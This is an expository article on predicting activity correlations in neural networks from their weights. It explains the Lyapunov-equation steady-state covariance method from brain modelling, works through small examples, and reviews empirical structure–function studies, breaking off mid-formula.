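# Predicting a neural network's activity correlations from its weights: does the steady-state covariance method from brain modelling transfer?

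## Wiring, activity and the question of predicting one from the other

A neural network consists of many simple elements and the connections between them. In a brain the elements are neurons, or whole regions at a coarser scale. In an artificial network they are numbers that a computer updates by fixed rules. Researchers can describe either kind of network by listing its connections and their strengths, or by recording its activity and noting which elements tend to rise and fall together. The two descriptions must be related, since activity travels along connections, but it is unclear how much of the activity pattern researchers could predict from the connections alone.

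Brain modellers have a standard method for predicting activity correlations from wiring. They treat the brain as a linear network with random noise entering every region. From the anatomical map, they calculate how strongly each pair of regions should covary in the steady state by solving a matrix equation called the Lyapunov equation, then compare the result with correlations from brain scans. A trained artificial network looks like an easier case, because its connections are all known exactly. Can those connections alone be used to predict which two units will tend to be active together, without running the network?

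### Units, weights and correlation

A unit is one node of a network: a neuron, a brain region, an artificial neuron, or an attention head (a component of language models, explained below). The weight graph consists of the units and the weights that connect them. Each weight has a direction and a sign. A weight of −2 from one unit to another means the receiving unit multiplies the sender's activity by −2 before adding it to its total.

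Take two units, A and B, that read the same two inputs. A adds the inputs, so its weights are +1 and +1. B subtracts input 2 from input 1, so its weights are +1 and −1. Nothing connects A to B. Four samples of input produce the following activity:

| Sample | Input 1 | Input 2 | Unit A | Unit B | A × B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1 | 3 | 1 | 3 |
| 2 | 2 | −1 | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| 3 | −2 | 1 | −1 | −3 | 3 |
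| 4 | −2 | −1 | −3 | −1 | 3 |

Both units average zero over the four samples. Their covariance is the average product of their deviations from those averages, which here is (3 + 3 + 3 + 3)/4 = 3. A unit's variance is its covariance with itself, which is (9 + 1 + 1 + 9)/4 = 5 for A and also 5 for B. The correlation is the covariance divided by the square root of the product of the variances, which puts every pair of units on the same scale from −1 to 1. For A and B it is 3/√(5 × 5) = 0.6.

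So the two units are fairly strongly correlated although no weight joins them. Swapping the two input columns makes input 2 vary more than input 1. The variances stay at 5, but the covariance becomes −3 and the correlation −0.6. If both inputs take only the values 1 and −1, in all four combinations, the correlation is zero. The weights are the same in all three cases, so weights alone do not determine correlations. Predicting them also requires a description of the inputs, including at least how much each one varies and how they covary.

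### Structural, functional and effective connectivity

Neuroscientists use "connectivity" in three senses. *Structural and Functional Brain Networks* (Park and Friston, 2013) defines structural connectivity as the anatomical links between units, functional connectivity as the undirected statistical dependence between their activities, and effective connectivity as the directed influence of one unit on another under a particular causal model. A 2011 review by Karl Friston is mainly about the distinction between functional and effective connectivity. *Analysing connectivity with Granger causality and dynamic causal modelling* (Friston, Moran and Seth, 2013) explains that one can detect functional connectivity without assuming what causes it, whereas effective connectivity always depends on an explicit causal model.

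In the example above, the structural connectivity between A and B is zero and their functional connectivity is 0.6. Their effective connectivity is zero, because forcing A to a higher value would not change B. Park and Friston describe the same situation in brains, where the activity of two regions with no anatomical link can be correlated because a common source drives them or because signals pass between them through other regions.

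Researchers mostly estimate structural connectivity in living people with diffusion MRI, which is sensitive to the random movement of water molecules. Water moves more easily along a bundle of nerve fibres than across it, so software follows the direction of easiest movement from one small volume of tissue to the next and draws lines, called streamlines, between regions. The streamlines that link two regions serve as the estimate of their connection. Le Bihan (2026), in *40 Years of diffusion MRI in the brain*, warns that streamlines are reconstructions by an algorithm, not axons, and that false and missed connections are both common. The method also does not show the direction of a connection or, as Park and Friston point out, whether it is excitatory or inhibitory. A brain modeller who works from diffusion data therefore starts with a symmetric matrix that has no negative entries.

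An artificial network has none of these defects. Its weights are exact, and each has a direction and a sign.

Researchers usually measure functional connectivity in brains with functional MRI, which tracks blood oxygenation, a slow and indirect trace of neural activity. The volunteer often lies still with no task. Each region yields a series of values over time, and researchers correlate these series pair by pair. Liu, Luppi and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking methods for mapping functional connectivity in the brain*, stress that the result is a statistical construct with no ground truth. They computed 239 measures of association on scans of 326 healthy adults. Structural connectivity explained between none and a quarter of the variance in functional connectivity, depending on the measure. Any score for predicting activity from wiring therefore depends partly on the choice of statistic.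 The ordinary (Pearson) correlation used in the worked example remains the usual choice.

The same statistic can be computed for artificial networks by correlating activity across a set of inputs instead of over time. Songdechakraiwut and Wu (2025), in *Functional Connectomes of Neural Networks*, trained a layered network, fed it held-out data, and recorded each hidden unit's output for every item. They then correlated the output vectors for each pair of units and took absolute values, following a common practice in brain research. A test of predictions made from signed weights would do better to keep the signs of the correlations, because a sign error is one of the more informative ways for such a prediction to fail.

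*A Path Already Walked*, an anonymous 2026 position paper, matches structural connectivity to weights, functional connectivity to correlations of activations, and effective connectivity to the effects of interventions, either measured or approximated. Experimenters measure these effects by patching, which means overwriting one unit's activity during a run and observing what changes downstream. The approximation takes less computation and uses the Jacobian, the table of derivatives that gives the change in each later unit per small change in each earlier one. In a purely linear network, those derivatives are weights, or products of weights along a path, and are the same for every input. In a nonlinear network they vary from input to input, so the paper requires researchers to state which components count as units and which inputs they average over.

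### How the networks compute

In a layered, or feedforward, network, signals travel one way from input to output. Each unit multiplies the previous layer's activities by its weights, adds the products, and passes the sum through an activation function. A common choice is the rectified linear unit (ReLU), which leaves positive sums unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. If **h** is the vector of activities in one layer, **W** the matrix of weights to the next layer and φ the activation function, the next layer's activities are φ(**Wh**), usually with a constant added to each sum before φ is applied. The network does this once per layer. It has no noise of its own and does not settle over time, so its activity varies only because its inputs vary.

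A recurrent network contains loops, so its units receive one another's activity from the previous time step along with any new input. At the next time step, **h** becomes φ(**Wh** + **Ux**), where **x** is the current input and **U** holds the input weights. Past activity therefore affects present activity, much as in the brain models. *The computational role of structure in neural activity and connectivity* (Ostojic and Fusi, 2023) unrolls such a network, treating each time step as a layer and using the same weights in every layer. Samples for a correlation can come from different time steps, different inputs, or both.

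A transformer, the architecture behind most current language models, processes text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token it keeps a running vector, the residual stream, and each layer reads from that vector and adds something back. A layer contains a feedforward network, which handles each token separately, and a set of attention heads, which carry information between tokens. A head computes a "query" from the current token and compares it with "keys" from the tokens available to it. It turns the matches into positive attention weights that sum to one, and uses them to average "values" from those tokens. The matrices that produce queries, keys and values are fixed after training, but the head computes new attention weights for each text, so the model's stored weights do not include the strength of the link between two tokens.

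No single weight connects one attention head to another. *Transformer Connectomics* (Li, Han and colleagues, 2026) treats heads as units and builds structural connectivity from products of matrices. One matrix summarises what an earlier head writes into the residual stream, and the other summarises what a later head reads from it. The size of their product (the square root of the sum of its squared entries) measures how far the later head can pick up what the earlier one writes. Li and colleagues compute this separately for the later head's queries, keys and values and add the three numbers. For functional connectivity, they take the length of the vector that each head writes at each token and correlate these lengths across a large sample of text. Their structural measure can never be negative, so it cannot by itself predict the sign of a correlation. They say that it captures potential communication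 between heads, which may or may not occur on a given input, and that they borrow methods from brain research without claiming that transformers work like brains.

### Three problems that sound alike

Predicting correlations from weights is a forward problem, which means computing a matrix of correlations from the weights and a description of the inputs. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) addresses the closely related problem of estimating a particular layered network's average output from its weights, assuming Gaussian inputs. Its method carries an approximate description of the activity distribution from layer to layer, without running the network on any inputs. On ReLU networks with four hidden layers of 256 units, this beat ordinary sampling at computing budgets spanning seven orders of magnitude. Those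 networks had random weights, however, and the results may be quite different for trained networks.

Inferring weights from correlations is the inverse problem, and neuroscientists face it because they cannot measure connection strengths directly in a living brain. In dynamic causal modelling, they write down a model of how regions drive one another and how that activity produces the scanner's signal, then adjust the coupling strengths until the model fits the recording. *Network discovery with DCM* (Friston, Li and colleagues, 2011) uses this approach to infer a network's architecture from data. However, many wirings can fit the same data. Units A and B had variances of 5 and a covariance of 3 because they shared inputs. The same figures arise if B receives 0.6 times A's activity plus independent noise of variance 3.2, or if A receives 0.6 times B's activity plus independent noise of the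 same variance. The forward problem has no such ambiguity, because the weights and the distribution of inputs together fully determine the correlations, even when calculating them is hard.

A third task is to predict how the network responds to one particular input. This requires no approximation, because one can run the network and record its activity. Correlations are of little help here because they describe a tendency over many inputs. For example, one cannot tell from a correlation of 0.6 between A and B that A was 3 and B was 1 on the first sample.

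### Why the forward problem matters for interpretability

Interpretability researchers try to work out what a trained network is doing internally. Weights appeal to them because weights are complete and stay fixed after training, while recorded activity covers only the inputs that someone tried. A post written at the safety organisation Apollo Research, *activation space interpretability may be doomed*, adds that activity also carries structure from the data that the network never uses. In its example, a network's two inputs always fall on a complicated curve. The network treats them as unrelated, but the curve still shows up in its activity, and a researcher may mistake it for something the network has learned. A calculation that keeps weights and input statistics apart would help, because researchers could change the assumed inputs and see which correlations remain. It might also help with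 rare behaviour, since Wu and colleagues found that their methods' advantage over sampling grew as the event became less likely.

There are good reasons to expect only modest insight from predicting activity correlations from weights. One commenter on the Apollo post objected that however well people know a classifier's weights, they cannot judge its safety without knowing what the two classes it separates are. In *Circuit Insights*, Golimblevskaia, Jain and colleagues (2025) used weights to describe internal features of language models. For features that respond to particular tokens, the descriptions matched or beat those from activity-based methods. But the team still ran the model to check each candidate token, and they argue that weights alone cannot explain the many features that depend on context. Correlations also leave out some of the information in weights. Ostojic and Fusi describe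 trained networks whose units respond to stimuli in seemingly random mixtures, with no visible grouping, even though their input and output weights, taken together, divide them into groups with different functions.

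## Computing steady-state covariance from a connection matrix

In this method, brain modellers use random noise in place of a description of the inputs. The connections spread this noise, and the correlations can be calculated from the weights with algebra.

### The model and its stability condition

Let **x** be the vector of activities of n units, each measured as a deviation from its resting value. Over a short time dt, the activities change by

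d**x** = (−**x** + c**Wx**) dt + s d**B**

Here **W** is the structural connectivity, with the weight from unit j to unit i in row i and column j. The global coupling c is a scalar that multiplies every weight. The term −**x** pulls each unit back towards rest, so that a disturbance to an isolated unit shrinks to about 37% of its size in one unit of time. The last term is white noise of strength s, which gives each unit random pushes that are independent over time and across units. The equation describes an Ornstein–Uhlenbeck process.

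Galán (2008), in *On How Network Architecture Determines the Dominant Patterns of Spontaneous Neural Activity*, derived a linear equation of this kind from a more realistic, standard model of firing rates, in which a neuron's response levels off as its input grows. Without a stimulus, only weak background noise drives the neurons, and they stay far below the level at which their responses flatten. Galán therefore treated the response as a straight line around the resting state.

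Whether the activity settles depends on the eigenvalues of c**W**. An eigenvector is a pattern of activity that the connections reproduce scaled by a number λ, its eigenvalue. In such a pattern, each unit loses activity at a rate of 1 through the pull towards rest and regains it at a rate of λ from its inputs. The pattern fades if λ is below 1 and grows without limit if λ is above 1. Directed connections can also have complex eigenvalues, which belong to patterns that oscillate. The general condition, given in *A Graph Theoretic Interpretation of Neural Complexity* (Barnett, Buckley and Bullock, 2011), is that every eigenvalue must have a real part below 1. For symmetric weights, *Analytical Operations Relate Structural and Functional Connectivity in the Brain* (Saggio, Ritter and Jirsa, 2016) expresses the same limit as a critical coupling, equal to 1 divided by the largest eigenvalue of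 **W**, that c must stay below.

### The Lyapunov equation

We define **A** = −**I** + c**W**, where **I** is the identity matrix. At a given moment, the activities **x** have covariance matrix **C**. After a short time dt, **x** becomes **x** + **Ax** dt plus noise with covariance **Q** dt. If the noise is independent across units and equally strong in each, **Q** = s²**I**.

To get the new covariance, multiply the new activity vector by its own transpose, average, and drop terms in dt², which are negligible for short times. The push is independent of **x**, so the cross terms between them average to zero. What remains is

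**C** + (**AC** + **CA**ᵀ + **Q**) dt

In the steady state the covariance no longer changes, so the bracket must equal zero:

**AC** + **CA**ᵀ + **Q** = 0

This is the Lyapunov equation. For a single unit with no connections, **A** is −1 and the equation becomes −2C + s² = 0. The variance C is therefore s²/2, the level at which the incoming noise balances the pull towards rest.

With **A** and **Q** given, the equation is linear in the entries of **C**, so a computer can solve it directly without simulating the network. A covariance matrix is symmetric, so it has n(n + 1)/2 separate entries, or 2,211 unknowns for the 66 brain regions in Saggio and colleagues' data. Barnett and colleagues note that the solution is unique whenever the stability condition holds, and that efficient algorithms exist.

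The correlation between units i and j is then Cᵢⱼ/√(CᵢᵢCⱼⱼ), as in the earlier four-sample example. If the noise is equally strong everywhere, doubling s multiplies every entry of **C** by four but doesn't change the correlations, so c is the only adjustable number that affects them.

Diffusion MRI yields symmetric connections, and for these the solution has a simple closed form. If **W** is symmetric, so is **A**. Try **C** = −(s²/2)**A**⁻¹. Then **AC** and **CA**ᵀ each equal −(s²/2)**I**, and together they cancel **Q**. Therefore

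**C** = (s²/2)(**I** − c**W**)⁻¹

Saggio and colleagues use this formula, which requires equal noise as well as symmetric weights. For unequal noise, they suggest replacing s² with the noise covariance matrix, but the resulting product is generally not symmetric, so it cannot be a covariance matrix. They also extend the formula to directed connections by truncating an infinite series. In both cases, solving the full Lyapunov equation is safer.

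### How unconnected units become correlated

One can expand the inverse in the symmetric formula in the same way as 1/(1 − r) = 1 + r + r² + …:

(**I** − c**W**)⁻¹ = **I** + c**W** + c²**W**² + c³**W**³ + …

The entry of **W**² for units i and j is the sum, over every two-step path between them, of the product of the two weights along the path. **W**³ does the same for three-step paths, and so on for higher powers. Paths may visit the same unit more than once. Two units with no direct connection therefore still covary if any path joins them.

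Consider three units in a line, 1–2–3, with symmetric connections of weight w between neighbours and none between the ends. Let w already include the global coupling. The shortest path from unit 1 to unit 3 has two steps and contributes w². Two four-step paths, one that doubles back to unit 1 and one that doubles back from unit 3, add 2w⁴, and longer paths continue the series. Inverting the matrix gives the total:

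**C** = (s²/2) × 1/(1 − 2w²) × the matrix below

| | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unit 1 | 1 − w² | w | w² |
| Unit 2 | w | 1 | w |
| Unit 3 | w² | w | 1 − w² |

Dividing the covariance of units 1 and 3 by their common variance gives a correlation of w²/(1 − w²). The correlation between neighbours is w/√(1 − w²). The largest eigenvalue of this network is √2 × w, so the steady state exists only for w below about 0.707.

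| Weight w, including global coupling | Correlation of neighbours | Correlation of the unconnected ends |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.10 | 0.01 |
| 0.3 | 0.31 | 0.10 |
| 0.5 | 0.58 | 0.33 |
| 0.6 | 0.75 | 0.56 |
| 0.7 | 0.98 | 0.96 |

Raising the coupling w from 0.5 to 0.6 raises the correlation between the ends from 0.33 to 0.56. The relative strengths of the correlations also change. At w = 0.1, the ends are a tenth as strongly correlated as neighbours, and the correlation matrix looks much like the wiring diagram. At w = 0.7, connected and unconnected pairs are almost equally correlated. This happens because one pattern of activity fades very slowly close to the stability limit, so noise accumulates in it until it dominates the others. In the line, all three units rise and fall together in this pattern. At w = 0.7, the variance of the middle unit is 50 times what it would be without connections.

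Fitting c to measured correlations therefore sets how much indirect paths count. Saggio and colleagues show that with weak coupling, the covariance is approximately the identity matrix plus a multiple of **W**, so the prediction does little more than reproduce the direct connections.

If no weight is negative, as with diffusion data, every term in the path series is zero or positive, so the model cannot predict a negative correlation. Negative weights, which artificial networks can have, make negative correlations possible, but the path series may then fail to converge even though the network is stable. The series converges only if every eigenvalue of c**W** has a magnitude below 1, whereas stability requires only that every eigenvalue have a real part below 1. For example, if three units all inhibit one another with weight −0.6, the eigenvalues are −1.2, 0.6 and 0.6. The series diverges,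 but the network is stable, and the closed formula correctly gives each pair a correlation of −0.375.

### Directed connections and shared drivers

If connections have a direction, noise travels only one way along each of them. Barnett and colleagues expand the solution of the Lyapunov equation for this case. With equal noise, and with c absorbed into **W**, it begins

**C** = (s²/2) × [**I** + ½(**W** + **W**ᵀ) + ¼(**W**² + 2**WW**ᵀ + (**W**ᵀ)²) + …]

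The entry of **WW**ᵀ for units i and j is the sum, over every unit that sends connections to both, of the product of its two weights. Higher terms are similar sums over longer pairs of paths from a common source. Two units therefore covary to the extent that noise entering at a single unit, which may be one of the two, reaches both.

Suppose that unit 1 drives units 2 and 3 with weight w each, and that there are no other connections. The Lyapunov equation can be solved one entry at a time:

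- Unit 1 receives only its own noise, so its variance is s²/2.
- For units 1 and 2, the equation reads −2C₁₂ + wC₁₁ = 0, which gives C₁₂ = ws²/4. By symmetry, C₁₃ is the same.
- For units 2 and 3, it reads −2C₂₃ + wC₁₂ + wC₁₃ = 0, which gives C₂₃ = w²s²/4.
- For the variance of unit 2, it reads −2C₂₂ + 2wC₁₂ + s² = 0, which gives C₂₂ = s²/2 + w²s²/4. Unit 3 has the same variance.

The correlation between the two driven units is C₂₃/C₂₂ = w²/(2 + w²), which is 0.11 for w = 0.5 and 0.33 for w = 1. If the driver excites one unit with weight 1 and inhibits the other with weight −1, the correlation is −0.33. If it inhibits both, the correlation is positive, because both units fall when the driver rises. The network has no loops, so all the eigenvalues of its connection matrix are zero and it is stable for any w. It therefore has no critical coupling at which the correlations rise sharply.

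Reversing both arrows, so that units 2 and 3 drive unit 1, makes the correlation between units 2 and 3 zero, because no noise reaches both of them. A symmetric connection matrix would be the same for both networks. *From correlation to causation* (Schiefer, Niederbühl and colleagues, 2018) uses the difference between such networks to infer the direction of connections from recordings. In its linear model, two units with a common target have a non-zero entry in the inverse of the covariance matrix even when they do not influence each other.

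### A version without time

Some modellers leave out the dynamics and write

**x** = c**Wx** + **e**

where **e** is random noise, drawn afresh for each observation. In *Relating Structural and Functional Connectivity in MRI* (2015), Messé, Benali and Marrelec call this a spatial autoregressive model. Moving c**Wx** to the left and inverting gives **x** = (**I** − c**W**)⁻¹**e**, so the covariance is

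**C** = (**I** − c**W**)⁻¹ **D** (**I** − c**W**)⁻ᵀ

where **D** is a diagonal matrix of noise variances and the superscript −ᵀ means the transpose of the inverse. Messé and colleagues scale each row of **W** to sum to 1 and keep c between 0 and 1. Each region's activity is then a fraction c of the weighted average of its neighbours' activity, plus a part of its own. The scaling guarantees that the inverse exists, but it generally turns a symmetric matrix into an asymmetric one, because regions with many connections have larger row sums to divide by.

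The static model has no memory. As Gilson, Zamora-López and colleagues (2020) explain in *Model-based whole-brain effective connectivity to study distributed cognition in health and disease*, its successive observations are independent, whereas activity in the Ornstein–Uhlenbeck process is correlated from one moment to the next. The two models also give different correlations at a single moment, even with the same weights and equal noise:

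| Network and pair of units | Weight w | Noise-driven dynamics | Static model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Symmetric line, the two ends | 0.5 | 0.33 | 0.71 |
| Symmetric line, the two ends | 0.6 | 0.56 | 0.91 |
| Shared driver, the two driven units | 0.5 | 0.11 | 0.20 |
| Shared driver, the two driven units | 1 | 0.33 | 0.50 |

The difference arises because a unit in the dynamic model responds to its input gradually, and the driver's activity has partly changed by the time the response builds up. In the shared-driver network, this halves the driver's contribution to both the covariance and the variances of the driven units, so their correlation is w²/(2 + w²), compared with w²/(1 + w²) in the static model. More generally, relative to the variance of an isolated unit, a pair of paths with k and l steps from a common source has a coefficient of (k + l)!/(k! l! 2ᵏ⁺ˡ) in the dynamic model and 1 in the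 static model. A global coupling fitted with one model therefore has no direct meaning in the other. A layered network computes each layer in a single pass, which is closer to the static model.

### Origins of the calculation

The difference between the static and dynamic versions caused confusion early on. In *A measure for brain complexity*, Tononi, Sporns and Edelman (1994) proposed a measure of how far a nervous system combines specialised parts with coordination of the whole. To calculate it from a connection matrix, they derived a covariance from a linear network with Gaussian noise. As Barnett and colleagues reproduce it, the network's equation has the same time on both sides, like the static model. They nevertheless read it as a process that moves in discrete steps, and they report an error in the covariance that the 1994 paper derived for it. They also considered discrete steps unrealistic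 for a brain. They had already moved to a continuous-time Ornstein–Uhlenbeck process in an earlier paper, *Neural complexity and structural connectivity*, and they kept it in 2011.

Galán's 2008 paper applied the calculation to local networks of neurons to predict which patterns of spontaneous activity would dominate. Galán worked in discrete time, with a matrix **M** that carries the activity from one step to the next. The steady-state covariance then satisfies **C** = **MCM**ᵀ + **Q**, provided that every eigenvalue of **M** has a magnitude below 1. As the steps become shorter, this equation approaches the continuous one. Galán tested the result on a simulated sheet of 900 neurons, in which each neuron excited some neighbours and inhibited others depending on distance, with 25% random variation. The predicted covariances matched the simulated ones almost perfectly. Since the simulation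 used the linearised equation, the match confirms the algebra but does not show whether real neurons respond linearly enough. Other groups have derived the same covariance in different ways, several of which Saggio and colleagues list.

### Where the noise enters

Control engineers had the same matrix under another name. They ask how easily someone could steer a linear network into a given state by sending signals to chosen units, and they summarise the answer in the controllability Gramian. A kick to the network at time zero has turned into e^(**A**t) times that kick by time t. Summing the effects of all past kicks gives

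**C** = ∫ e^(**A**t) **Q** e^(**A**ᵀt) dt, from t = 0 to infinity

The steady-state covariance solves the Lyapunov equation, and it is also the controllability Gramian if **Q** describes the units that receive the control signals. The patterns that noise often produces are therefore the ones a controller could produce with little effort.

Chiêm, Crevecoeur and Delvenne (2021), in *Structure-Informed Functional Connectivity Driven by Identifiable and State-Specific Control Regions*, use this identity with noise entering only some of the units. They simulated a ten-unit network with noise entering at three units, then searched for the set of input units whose predicted correlations best fitted the simulated ones, and recovered the correct three. On brain data, they keep the anatomy fixed and choose a separate set of input regions for rest and for each task.

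The choice of noise can matter more than the weights. If noise enters only the middle unit of the symmetric line 1–2–3, units 1 and 3 receive the same input from unit 2 and have no noise of their own, so any difference between them fades away. Their correlation is then exactly 1 for every non-zero w that keeps the system stable, compared with 0.01 when all three units had equal noise and w was 0.1.

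### Many connection matrices, one covariance

As with units A and B earlier, different wirings can produce the same covariance. Suppose unit 1 excites unit 2 with weight a, and unit 2 inhibits unit 1 with weight −a. With equal noise, the two influences cancel in the Lyapunov equation, so the correlation is zero for any a. The covariance matrix is the same as that of two unconnected units.

Casti, Baggio and colleagues (2023), in *Dynamic Brain Networks with Prescribed Functional Connectivity*, describe all the networks that share a covariance. The Lyapunov equation requires **AC** and its transpose to add up to −**Q**, which determines the symmetric part of **AC** and nothing else. One can add any skew-symmetric matrix **S**, meaning one whose transpose is −**S**, and obtain another stable network:

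**A** = (−½**Q** + **S**)**C**⁻¹

Every choice of **S** gives a different **A** with the same **C**, and every stable **A** with that covariance comes from some **S**. **S** has n(n − 1)/2 free entries, or 2,145 for 66 regions. With equal noise, setting **S** to zero gives the only symmetric solution. *Sparse dynamic network reconstruction through L1-regularization of a Lyapunov equation* (2024) shows three visibly different eight-unit matrices that all produce the same covariance.

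These hidden differences affect how a network behaves. Casti and colleagues show that a large **S** makes a network return to rest more reliably and respond more to fast inputs, and that it can amplify some disturbances before they die out. They also found that **S** was much larger in connection matrices other researchers had estimated from brain scans of 20 mice than in comparable random matrices, so treating brain connections as symmetric may discard a lot of information. Timing can reveal the missing part because, according to *Correlated fluctuations in strongly-coupled binary networks beyond equilibrium* (2015), the covariance and its slope at zero time lag together uniquely determine the connections of an Ornstein–Uhlenbeck process. The slope shows how each unit's activity relates to the others' a moment later.

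The ambiguity limits what a successful prediction of correlations proves, because a quite different set of weights could have predicted the same correlations.

### Four assumptions

The calculation depends on four assumptions, and a trained artificial network may violate any of them.

1. Activity fluctuates around one stable state. The derivation sets the change in covariance to zero, which makes sense only if the network has settled and its statistics no longer drift. If an eigenvalue crosses the stability limit, the linear model predicts unlimited growth. In a real network, Galán points out, activity would grow until the neurons saturated, and the linear equation would no longer apply.

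2. The modeller knows the driving noise. Most brain models assume that it is independent and equally strong in all units, mainly because nobody can measure it. In an artificial network the covariance of the data takes its place, and data are rarely independent or equal across inputs.

3. Units respond linearly. Galán defends this for weak spontaneous activity but expects a stimulus to drive the model quickly into saturation. Saggio and colleagues compared the symmetric formula with a simulation of a nonlinear model of brain regions and found a correlation of 0.95 between the two sets of predicted correlations. Their simulated noise was very weak, however, which kept the regions close to rest, where a straight line is a good approximation.

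4. The connections are fixed and complete. If **W** leaves out a unit that drives two others, its influence becomes part of the noise, and the noise in those two units is no longer independent. In the shared-driver network with w = 1, a modeller who did not know about unit 1 would predict a correlation of zero between units 2 and 3, and would measure 0.33.

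## How well the calculation predicts correlations in brains

Researchers score a prediction by computing the Pearson correlation, r, between the predicted and measured correlations across all pairs of brain regions. The square of r is the share of the variation between pairs that the prediction accounts for. With one fitted parameter, r for individual people is mostly between 0.2 and 0.45. Averaging over people raises it to as much as 0.7. Some teams report higher scores, but their models have much more freedom to fit the data.

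### Tests on individuals and groups

Honey, Sporns and colleagues (2009) ran an early test with a nonlinear model in *Predicting human resting-state functional connectivity from structural connectivity*. They scanned five men to trace their nerve fibres, and recorded their resting activity on two separate days. They divided the cortex into 998 small patches, each with a simulated population of excitatory and inhibitory neurons, and used the traced fibres to set the coupling between patches. They then simulated 16 minutes of activity, converted it into an fMRI signal and computed the correlations. Simulated and measured correlations agreed with r = 0.46 for patches with a direct connection and r = 0.37 for patches with only an indirect one. After the team averaged the patches into 66 larger regions, r was 0.70 for direct connections and 0.23 for indirect ones.

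For directly connected pairs, the connection strengths alone did slightly better than the simulation, correlating with functional connectivity at 0.53 for the patches and 0.82 for the larger regions. The simulation was more useful for pairs with no direct connection, which the wiring map cannot rank because it gives them all a value of zero. Honey and colleagues also tried a much simpler calculation on those of these pairs that were patches joined by a two-step path. They multiplied the weights along each such path and added up the products, which gives the **W**² term of the path series. The sums correlated with the measured values at 0.29. *Brain Connectivity Studies on Structure-Function Relationships*, a survey, describes a later analysis in which paths of up to three steps contributed most to functional correlations.

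Saggio and colleagues tested the steady-state formula on data from 14 healthy adults, with each brain divided into 66 regions, and fitted only the global coupling c. When they applied the formula to the group's average connection matrix, the prediction had a correlation of 0.54 with the group's average functional connectivity. When they instead made a prediction for each person and averaged the predictions, the correlation rose to 0.64. Averaging before applying the formula gives a different result from averaging afterward because the formula is a nonlinear function of the weights, even though the model's dynamics are linear.

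A related linear model treats activity as something that diffuses along connections. Abdelnour, Voss and Raj (2014), in *Network diffusion accurately models the relationship between structural and functional brain connectivity*, divide each connection by the square root of the product of the two regions' total connection strengths. Subtracting the result from the identity matrix gives a matrix **L**, the normalised Laplacian. Their predicted functional connectivity is

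exp(−βt**L**)

where the product of the decay rate β and the time t is the only fitted parameter. This is closely related to the steady-state covariance. Suppose that every region receives one independent kick of equal strength at time zero, and no noise after that. The covariance at time t/2 is then exactly exp(−βt**L**). The steady-state calculation adds up what remains of the kicks from all past times, whereas the diffusion model takes a single moment. It also needs no stability limit, since no eigenvalue of **L** is negative.

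For eight people and 90 brain regions, the diffusion model scored between 0.37 and 0.45. The connection strengths alone scored 0.23 to 0.27, an older linear model based on Galán's work 0.31 to 0.36, and the nonlinear model of Honey and colleagues 0.31 to 0.41. The comparison was somewhat unfair to the older linear model, because the team chose its parameters to minimise the absolute error but tuned the other two models for the highest correlation. Diffusion's advantage over the nonlinear model disappeared when the team averaged across the eight people.

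Abdelnour, Dayan and colleagues (2018), in *Functional brain connectivity is predictable from anatomic network's Laplacian eigen-structure*, extended this model and tested it on 26 people and 88 regions. They kept the eigenvectors of **L** as the patterns that make up functional connectivity, and gave a pattern with eigenvalue λ the strength

a exp(−αλ) + b

with a, α and b fitted to each person. The average score was 0.41, compared with 0.35 for the diffusion model and 0.26 for the nonlinear one. When the team replaced people's wiring with randomised networks that kept the overall distribution of connections, the scores fell, so the match depends on which regions the fibres join.

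The improvement over diffusion must come from the team leaving out two patterns, because the two extra parameters cannot explain it. The score covers only pairs of different regions. For these pairs, *a* only rescales the prediction and *b* has no effect when every pattern is included, which leaves the diffusion model. One omitted pattern was a nearly uniform background, which researchers usually remove from fMRI data. The other was a contrast between the left and right hemispheres, which the team distrusted because tractography misses many of the fibres between them.

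### Seven models on the same data

*Predicting functional connectivity from structural connectivity via computational models using MRI* (Messé, Rudrauf and colleagues, 2015) also compared the static linear model from the previous section with six more elaborate ones, using the same 21 volunteers and dividing the cortex into 160, 461 or 825 regions. The static model needs one matrix inversion, while the others simulate activity over time and then pass it through a model of blood flow. One of these, the rate model, is the noise-driven linear equation with added delays for the time signals take to travel. The other five are nonlinear.

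| Model | Parameters | Computing time per person, 160 regions | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Static linear (autoregressive) | 2 | 14 milliseconds | 1 |
| Rate: linear, noise-driven, with delays | 4 | 1.5 hours | 2 |
| Wilson–Cowan: excitatory and inhibitory populations | 10 | 1.4 hours | 2 |
| Neural mass: the type Honey and colleagues used | 23 | 3.6 hours | 2 |
| Kuramoto: coupled oscillators | 4 | 1.7 hours | 3 |
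| Connection strengths alone | none | none | 3 |
| Spiking neurons | 35 | 25 hours | 3 |
| FitzHugh–Nagumo: simplified nerve impulses | 8 | 1.4 hours | 4 |

The static model ranked first for nearly every person, but the differences were small. Models with the same rank did not differ significantly. At 160 regions, the scores were about 0.2 to 0.3, and they fell as the regions became smaller. Models that took longer to compute tended to predict worse.

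The nonlinear models had two disadvantages. Messé and colleagues tuned only the global coupling and took most other parameters from earlier papers, so some of these models might improve with further fitting. Simulations also contain sampling error, which an exact formula avoids. In Honey and colleagues' simulation, correlations from two consecutive eight-minute windows agreed at only 0.69 to 0.80. Messé and colleagues averaged three eight-minute runs, which reduces this error but does not remove it.

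Even so, the nonlinear detail improved the predictions very little. The team also compared the models' predictions with one another. For a given person, each model's prediction resembled the static model's, but once the team removed indirect similarities, the more elaborate models had little else in common. The team concluded that any success those models had came mainly from their linear part.

The main tests with few fitted parameters compare as follows:

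| Study | People | Regions | Model | What the team adjusted | r |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honey and colleagues, 2009 | 5 | 998 and 66 | Nonlinear neural mass | Rescaled the connection strengths | 0.46 and 0.70, group average, direct links only |
| Abdelnour and colleagues, 2014 | 8 | 90 | Diffusion | One diffusion time per person | 0.37–0.45, individuals |
| Messé and colleagues, 2015 | 21 | 160 | Static linear and six others | One coupling per model, for all people | About 0.2–0.3, individuals |
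| Saggio and colleagues, 2016 | 14 | 66 | Steady-state covariance | Global coupling | 0.54 or 0.64, group average |
| Abdelnour and colleagues, 2018 | 26 | 88 | Laplacian patterns | Three numbers per person, two patterns left out | 0.41, mean of individuals |

The rows are not directly comparable, because the teams scored different sets of pairs and processed their scans differently.

### Higher scores from more parameters

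In 2025, two linear models reported much closer fits. Kelemen, Goñi and colleagues (2025), in *A Linear Generative Framework for Structure-Function Coupling in the Human Brain*, write functional connectivity **B** as

**B** = **XOX**ᵀ

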